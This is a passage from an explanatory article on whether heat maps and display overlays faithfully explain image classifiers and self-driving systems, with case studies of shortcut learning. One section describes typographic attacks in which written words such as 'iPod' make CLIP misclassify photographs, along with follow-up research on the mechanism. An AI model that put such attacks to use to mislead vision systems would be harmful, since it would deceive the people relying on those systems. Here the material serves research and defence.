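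Their explanation is that a confident false positive comes from strong evidence for the disease, and that this evidence is in the chest even though the disease is not.

Enrichment is a crude proxy for how a radiologist uses a heat map, since a map that highlights the wrong lung gets a full score. The study also had no human readers. A program had extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some findings counted as wrong were probably right. But the audit by Zain and colleagues compared maps with the findings themselves and reached a similar conclusion. The experiment described earlier, in which heat maps failed to protect clinicians from biased models, is also consistent with that conclusion.

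In the convolutional network, missed diseases had more concentrated maps than healthy X-rays did, which suggests that the network had often found evidence of disease but not quite enough to report it. Sometimes the threshold was too high. With thresholds set at the NIH, DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs there but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked the affected Stanford X-rays well above most others. A concentrated map on a missed finding may therefore be accurate, in which case the remedy is to adjust the threshold.

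### What guidance and regulators ask for

Chapagai and colleagues note that international consensus guidance for trustworthy AI in health care lists explainability among its six principles. But they advise hospitals to rely on the model's confidence instead, and to set thresholds again using a sample of their own patients.

The US Food and Drug Administration classifies imaging software by its purpose. Its definition of triage software, which moves urgent scans up the queue, excludes software that highlights a location in the original image. Software that marks possible lung nodules on an X-ray is in a different category, and its manufacturer has to show that it improves the performance of people reading the X-rays. That requirement is sensible, but software could meet it with marks that don't show what the network relied on.

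### How boxes get onto a car's screen

An object detector gives each candidate object a score for every class it was trained to detect, along with the position and size of a box. Software drops the low-scoring candidates and, where boxes overlap heavily, keeps the one with the highest score. In cars, the boxes are usually three-dimensional and have a heading. A segmentation network assigns a class to each pixel, and software then draws an outline where the class changes or fits a curve through the pixels classed as lane markings. A tracking program links the objects from one moment to the next and works out their speeds.

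The screen shows a simplified version of this, in which Tesla's software draws a ready-made figure for each object. According to Not Tesla App's *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, walking pedestrians are animated, bicycles look different from motorcycles, and the figure of a dog also stands for other animals of a similar size, so a dog on the screen is weak evidence that the network detected a dog. The display also doesn't show how close the decision was. If an object scores 0.51 as a bicycle and 0.49 as a pedestrian, and the scores then swap, the figure changes completely even though the network's output has barely changed.

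Elon Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the screen is meant to let someone who knows nothing about computer vision "see if the car knows what's going on". Whether it also shows why the car acts as it does depends on the design of the driving system. In a modular system, one program recognises objects, another predicts where they will go, and a third, the planner, chooses a path around them. The planner works from the list of recognised objects, so a wrong label can directly cause a wrong manoeuvre.

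### The changing label in Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows this in detail. A test vehicle run by Uber hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the vehicle's records, which include the label and predicted path at each moment:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
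|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

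The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. For vehicles and bicycles in a lane, the goal was to travel along it. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the system discarded the object's past positions.

Suppose a program records a walker at 0, 0.7 and 1.4 metres from the kerb, half a second apart. From these positions it can predict 2.1 metres next. If it relabels the walker and discards the first two positions, it has only one position left and can't calculate a speed. In Tempe, almost every new label reset the predicted path to "stationary". When a label lasted long enough for the system to use past positions again, the system used the goal attached to that label and predicted that the woman would move along the lane, although she was walking across it.

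The system never labelled her a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Even a correct label would have helped only if it had persisted, because the system could predict such a crossing only by observing the person's speed while continuously classifying them as a pedestrian.

In this case, the labels do explain what the vehicle did, because the investigators knew the rules that connected the labels to the predictions, and the recorded predictions changed when they should have under those rules. The label alone would have been misleading, since someone who saw "bicycle" on a screen 2.5 seconds before the crash might have thought the system had understood the scene well enough.

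The labels explain only part of the crash. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had correctly predicted a collision, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. After that second, it still didn't brake hard, because it was designed to do so only when hard braking would prevent the collision entirely. The labels also couldn't have warned the operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency. Her tablet showed the route and the vehicle's movement, not the labels. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she was looking down until about a second before impact. The records were useful to the investigators, and Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes.

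### Shifting the highlighted objects

Some driving systems steer from the camera image without first listing the objects in it. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip maker NVIDIA trained a convolutional network to turn the image from one front camera into a steering command. They trained it on recordings of human driving but never explicitly taught it to detect the outline of a road. The network, later named PilotNet, has five convolutional layers followed by three layers that combine their results into a single number, 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn, so driving straight ahead gives 0.

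In a follow-up paper on how PilotNet makes its decisions, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) added an overlay, which a monitor in their test car displayed. They average the channels in each convolutional layer, then work backwards from the last one:

new mask = (mask from the layer above, enlarged) × (average activation in this layer)

If the enlarged mask is 0.5 at some position and the average activation there is 0.8, the new value is their product, 0.4, so an area stays bright only if it is active at every level. The late layers determine the general area and the early ones add fine detail, which makes the finished mask much sharper than a stretched grid.

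In the researchers' examples, the mask highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars. On a road without markings, it highlighted the cars parked along the side. It did not highlight a line from a crosswalk. It also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although as far as the team knew, the training data included no vehicles of that kind.

All this looks sensible, but the formula leaves out the three layers that turn the detected patterns into a steering command. The mask would highlight parked cars just as brightly even if those layers ignored them. The mask is therefore an activation overlay, although the team describes it as showing which regions contribute most to the output. That claim needs separate evidence, and the team provided some.

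They divided each image into two parts. The first contained everything in the mask above a threshold, plus a 30-pixel margin, and the second the rest. They then moved one part sideways, left the other in place, and recorded the change in the steering command. Over 200 images, moving the highlighted part changed the command almost as much as moving the whole image, and the change grew steadily with the distance moved. Moving only the background had a much smaller effect.

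This is a better test than covering regions with black patches, because a car could meet a lane marking a little further to the left on a real road, and the right response is known in advance. The result is good evidence that the highlighted areas, taken together, control most of the steering. It doesn't show that each highlighted object matters, since the lane markings could produce the whole effect and the construction vehicle none of it. Moving one object at a time would settle that. The 30-pixel margin also includes pixels that the overlay doesn't highlight, and Bojarski and colleagues report no comparison with other regions of the same size and shape.

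### Labels beside the decision

End-to-end driving systems are now sold commercially. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, described the company's system in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). A single network receives the camera images and produces the next action, without a separate stage that recognises vehicles or road boundaries. The same network can also output objects, traffic lights, road edges and a three-dimensional model of the scene. Elluswamy called these extra outputs "auxiliary" but said they help with finding faults and training the network to drive well.

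A side output of this kind can be correct even if the driving doesn't depend on it, like the horse detector in the first section's toy network. Labeling and driving are unlikely to be so completely separate in a real driving network, because training them together encourages them to share information. But a correct label is evidence only that the network represents the pedestrian, at least in the loose sense of the word.

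Elluswamy made a stronger claim in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (June 2026), where he compared the extra outputs to reasoning traces that help produce the right action. He said developers can therefore trace a wrong action back to what the network failed to understand. If a car parks too close to another one and the three-dimensional model puts the other car in the wrong place, the same mistake could plausibly explain both errors. To confirm this, the developers would have to correct the network's internal estimate of the other car's position and see whether the parking improves. Elluswamy's examples don't include such an intervention.

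Waymo, which operates robotaxis, also trains its system end to end but keeps explicit objects inside it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns for itself. Both go to a decoder that plans the car's path. A separate program checks that path before the car follows it, and Waymo lists safety checks while driving among the main uses for the explicit objects. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* adds that engineers can test the object component by itself, for instance by checking whether it found everything in a scene.

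A labelled object therefore has a clearer role at Waymo than at Tesla, but not the role it had in Tempe. The decoder also receives the embeddings, so the car could slow down for a pedestrian because of something in them that no label describes. An object on the screen shows what was available to the decoder and the safety checks, but not whether the labelled objects or the embeddings led to a particular manoeuvre.

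The companies disagree about whether explicit objects are worth keeping. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo promotes also favour Waymo. Elluswamy argues that a fixed interface between recognition and planning loses information. His example of a car waiting for the last of several chickens to cross the road shows how much a short list of labels would leave out. Both can be right, but a picture of labelled boxes can explain less of what the planner does as the planner receives richer information.

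Wayve, a British company that also uses a single network, has tried adding explanations in words. Its LINGO-1 model commented on driving scenes, and a later feature highlighted the objects that the comments mentioned. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that these highlights could help build trust in automated vehicles. But LINGO-1 did not drive the car, so its highlights could not show what the driving network had used.

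### A display that the planner has to use

Engineers from the robotaxi company Motional and researchers from MIT have tried to make the display show what the car's decisions are based on. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), published in *Nature* in 2026, turns the internal state of a planning network into scores for named concepts such as "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" and "Close to Cyclist". The final stage chooses what to do from these concepts alone. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that this changed driving performance by less than 1% in a comparison with leading planners.

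The team tested it on a real vehicle with a safety driver. At one spot, the vehicle kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator blamed the cone. The researchers removed the cone, in effect running a deletion test on the road, and the vehicle still stopped. This ruled out the most natural explanation. The display had shown the concept for a stopped vehicle, although no vehicle was there.

In another test, the vehicle detected a cyclist and stopped correctly, but the display showed that the experimental planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, so the safety driver became more careful. Later analysis showed that a backup safety system had braked. An ordinary screen with a box around the cyclist would have correctly shown that the vehicle had detected the cyclist, but it would have given the driver no reason for caution.

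Tomov, who works at Motional, calls explanations of this kind causally faithful. That is fair for the step from concepts to driving, which the design guarantees, but the design doesn't guarantee that the concepts are named accurately. A concept called "Close to Cyclist" could also respond to a pedestrian with a pushchair, and the planner would then act as if a cyclist were there. One can check for this as with any other detector, by showing the system many scenes with and without cyclists.

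## Case reports of shortcuts that overlays exposed or missed

The researchers who tested CW-Net ruled out an explanation by removing a traffic cone. Others have investigated shortcuts in image classifiers similarly. They noticed a suspicious cue in an overlay, then removed the cue from the picture, moved it or added it to other pictures. Some of these investigations also found cues that the overlays had not revealed.

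### A watermark on horse pictures

The toy network that recognises horses by a photographer's watermark has a real counterpart. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small brightness patterns in several areas of a picture and computes a weighted sum. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Average precision on horses was almost equal, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older design.

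In heat maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the neural network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest on a copyright mark in the lower left corner. The team searched the collection and found similar marks, unnoticed for almost a decade, on about a fifth of the horse pictures.

To confirm that the mark mattered, the team edited it out of a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's answer barely changed. They then added the mark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer to "horse". Removing the mark showed that the classifier depended on it to recognise that horse, and adding it showed that the mark could produce the answer with no horse in the picture.

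### Sorting heat maps into groups

Only a fifth of the horse pictures have the mark, so it can't explain all of the classifier's success. To find out what else the classifier relied on without inspecting every map, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). The program computes an LRP map for each picture, shrinks the maps to the same small size and links those that look alike. It then calculates the eigenvalues of a table derived from the links. Each group with almost no links to the other maps adds an eigenvalue close to zero, so the position of a jump in the sorted eigenvalues suggests how many groups there are.

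Suppose two maps highlight the lower left corner and two highlight the centre, and a link of strength 1 joins the maps in each pair. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The jump after the second eigenvalue suggests two groups, and a person can then look at a few maps from each group.

The analysis found four groups of maps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. One group highlighted horses with riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other show-jumping scenery. The other two highlighted the copyright mark, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The program probably separated these two because shrinking the maps to one shape put the mark in different places. If so, the method might miss a mark whose position varied from picture to picture.

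The analysis also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound on horses. The network accepts only square images, so software pads the others by repeating the pixels at their edges. Around aeroplanes this usually produces plain blue bands, and the network had learned to treat them as evidence for "aeroplane". When the team changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly. The team had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes and missed the shortcut even though the maps showed it, probably because blue around an aeroplane looks natural.

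### Markers that identify a hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech et al., 2018) studied chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the NIH and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. A network that could tell the two hospitals apart could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well without using any information from the lungs.

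The researchers first checked whether a network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from. The network they trained made only 14 mistakes on 30,450 X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. They then used class activation mapping to draw 7 by 7 maps of the evidence that an X-ray came from the NIH. In individual X-rays, the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark the left or right side of the body.

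The token stood out only because the researchers had subtracted each map's average. Without this step, almost every part of the image counted as evidence for the NIH. In a sample of 100 X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the token would therefore not solve the problem, although someone who saw only the finished overlay might think it would.

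These maps explain the network that identified hospitals, not the ones that diagnosed pneumonia. To test the pneumonia networks, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the way those cases were divided between the hospitals varied. The scores below are the chance that a network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

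| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | Score on new patients from both | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a good clue, the networks did better at the two hospitals that supplied the training data and worse in Indiana. A program that only ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would score about 0.76 with the split in the first row. The experiment is strong evidence that the pneumonia networks used differences between the hospitals, but it doesn't show that they used the token, which was in the X-rays throughout.

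The researchers found another cue without any overlay. A network that had to distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from those taken on its wards classified all 6,254 test images correctly. When the team looked through the images, they noticed that the hospital stored the emergency ones with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. Inversion affects every pixel, so a heat map has no particular place to highlight.

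### COVID-19 and the position of the shoulders

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way, using 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and more than 100,000 negative ones from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources would therefore predict the diagnosis.

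DeGrave and colleagues made the overlays with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. The overlays sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the X-ray, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers inferred that the networks were partly recognising the source of the X-ray.

Their second method shows what would have to change for an X-ray to look as if it came from the other group. They trained one network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and another to do the reverse, with a penalty if converting an image there and back didn't restore the original. The converted images had different markers and different brightness along the borders, which supported the suspicion raised by the heat maps. The networks also made the lungs more opaque to add signs of COVID-19 and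 less opaque to remove them, a detail that a red area on a heat map can't show. This change in opacity matches what radiologists look for, so a network could learn real signs of the disease from these images as well as shortcuts.

The converting networks learned what distinguishes the two groups of images, which might not be what the classifiers used. DeGrave and colleagues therefore tested the classifiers on the converted images, and they reliably gave the opposite diagnosis. The changes together were enough to reverse the diagnosis, but this test doesn't show which of them mattered.

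More specific tests settled this for two of the cues. The researchers swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the odds as much for the positive X-ray, and only four raised them as much for the negative one. They also moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where positive X-rays usually show them, and the odds rose about 700-fold. The heat map highlighted the shoulders only after the move.

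The networks lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals. But some shortcuts can still work at another hospital, so a classifier can pass a test there partly by using one. In a second dataset, from Spain, the patients' position differed between positive and negative X-rays in a similar way.

### Written words that override the picture

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined neurons in CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures. For each neuron, they looked at a synthetic picture and at the photographs and images of English words that activated it most. One neuron responded to spiders, to drawings of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$".

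If a word and an object activate the same neuron, later steps can't distinguish them from that neuron alone. This suggested that writing could change how CLIP classified an object. According to OpenAI, where the team worked, activating the finance neuron with dollar signs made the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* shows a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The writing covered part of the animal, but that can't explain why CLIP's answer matched the written word. The Decoder describes an apple that CLIP classified as an iPod because of a handwritten note with that word.

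The idea came only partly from the display. The article credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that the model was learning to read, and with proposing such attacks once the team knew that CLIP used text to classify images. The display also failed to show how CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco. The team found no neuron for the city and suspected that a combination of neurons represented it.

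*SCAM* (2025) confirmed the weakness on a larger scale. It contains 1,162 real photographs with misleading words and reports that the words significantly reduce the accuracy of models that combine images and text. *Dyslexify*, a 2026 conference paper, traces part of the mechanism to attention heads in the later half of CLIP's image network that pass written text on to the token used for the final answer. Switching these heads off improved performance on pictures with misleading words by up to 22.06% and reduced accuracy on ordinary ones by less than 1%. This is better evidence of how the words take effect than a neuron's activations are, because the experiment changed the network itself.

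### Models trained without labels

CLIP and many other general-purpose image models learn without class labels, and other people then build classifiers on top of them. A shortcut in the underlying model can spread to all of these classifiers. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts of this kind. As there was no class score to explain, they explained why a model treats two images as similar. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers. Their method, BiLRP, divides the sum among pairs of patches:

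link between patch p and patch q = Σₖ Rₖ(p) × R′ₖ(q)

Here Rₖ(p) is the share of the k-th number that LRP assigns to patch p of the first image, and R′ₖ(q) is the corresponding share for patch q of the second. Suppose each list has only one number. In the first X-ray it is 5, of which 3 comes from a written note and 2 from the lungs. In the second it is 4, of which 3 comes from a note and 1 from the lungs. The similarity is 5 × 4 = 20. The link between the notes accounts for 3 × 3 = 9 of this, and the link between the lungs for 2 × 1 = 2.

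The overlay draws the strongest links as lines between the two images. For PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, the lines between X-rays of COVID-19 patients joined written notes. Kauffmann and colleagues inferred that a classifier built on this model could inherit its reliance on text. Their own classifier was right about every NIH image, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 COVID-negative X-rays (40%) from the collection that also supplied the positive ones. They attribute these errors to the text. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the sample is small and the two collections differ in more than their notes.

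A test on trucks is more convincing. The lines between two photographs of garbage trucks joined the text of a logo when the model was CLIP, but joined the trucks themselves with two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. The team then added a logo to every photograph, so that it no longer helped to identify garbage trucks. They also tried removing the channels in one early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. These are the accuracies on eight kinds of truck:

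| Model | Original photographs | Logo on every photograph |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without the text channels | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

Only the model whose overlay had pointed to the logo lost much accuracy, and removing the text channels almost eliminated the loss.

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied programs that look for manufacturing defects by comparing a product with pictures of good ones. One of them, D2Neighbors, measures the distance between images pixel by pixel. Its heat maps mostly highlighted the defects, but they also highlighted some of the background for no clear reason. To explain this, the team rewrote each image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns and calculated how much each pattern contributed. Much of the unexplained highlighting came from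 very fine patterns, which have nothing to do with defects.

They confirmed this by shrinking the photographs with better software that smooths out fine detail. Although the pictures were higher quality, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the input slightly before the comparison made the program almost immune to the change.

The team presents its work as the first to show such shortcuts in models trained without labels. But *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found them, at least in some cases, in every anomaly detection model it examined.

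### What the cases can't show

*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, lists shortcuts in fields from medical imaging to finance. Such a list can't show how often overlays succeed, because ten published discoveries could come from 12 attempts or from 1,000. Someone who sees nothing odd in the heat maps and puts a flawed classifier into use has nothing to publish and may never learn of the mistake. Experiments with planted cues can measure the success rate because the researchers know how many shortcuts there are to find. The results of those experiments, described earlier, were much less encouraging than these cases.

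The published cases are probably also easier to spot than most shortcuts. A copyright mark, a metal token and the word "iPod" are all compact, and anyone can see that they are irrelevant once a map highlights them. Experts missed the blue padding around aeroplanes, which was only a little less conspicuous.

A map of positions can expose a shortcut that relies on the wrong part of an image, such as a corner of an X-ray, but not one that relies on the colour, texture or sharpness of the object itself. For example, if one hospital has both sicker patients and a sharper scanner, a network might diagnose pneumonia from the crispness of the lung tissue. Its heat map would highlight the lungs, so a radiologist would have no reason to object. The maps of the defect-finding program similarly looked largely right, and only an analysis by fineness of detail revealed the problem.

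Changing such a property across the whole image can reveal what the map leaves out. For example, researchers can blur or sharpen every X-ray, invert its colours or change its compression, then check whether the diagnoses change even though the lungs are the same.
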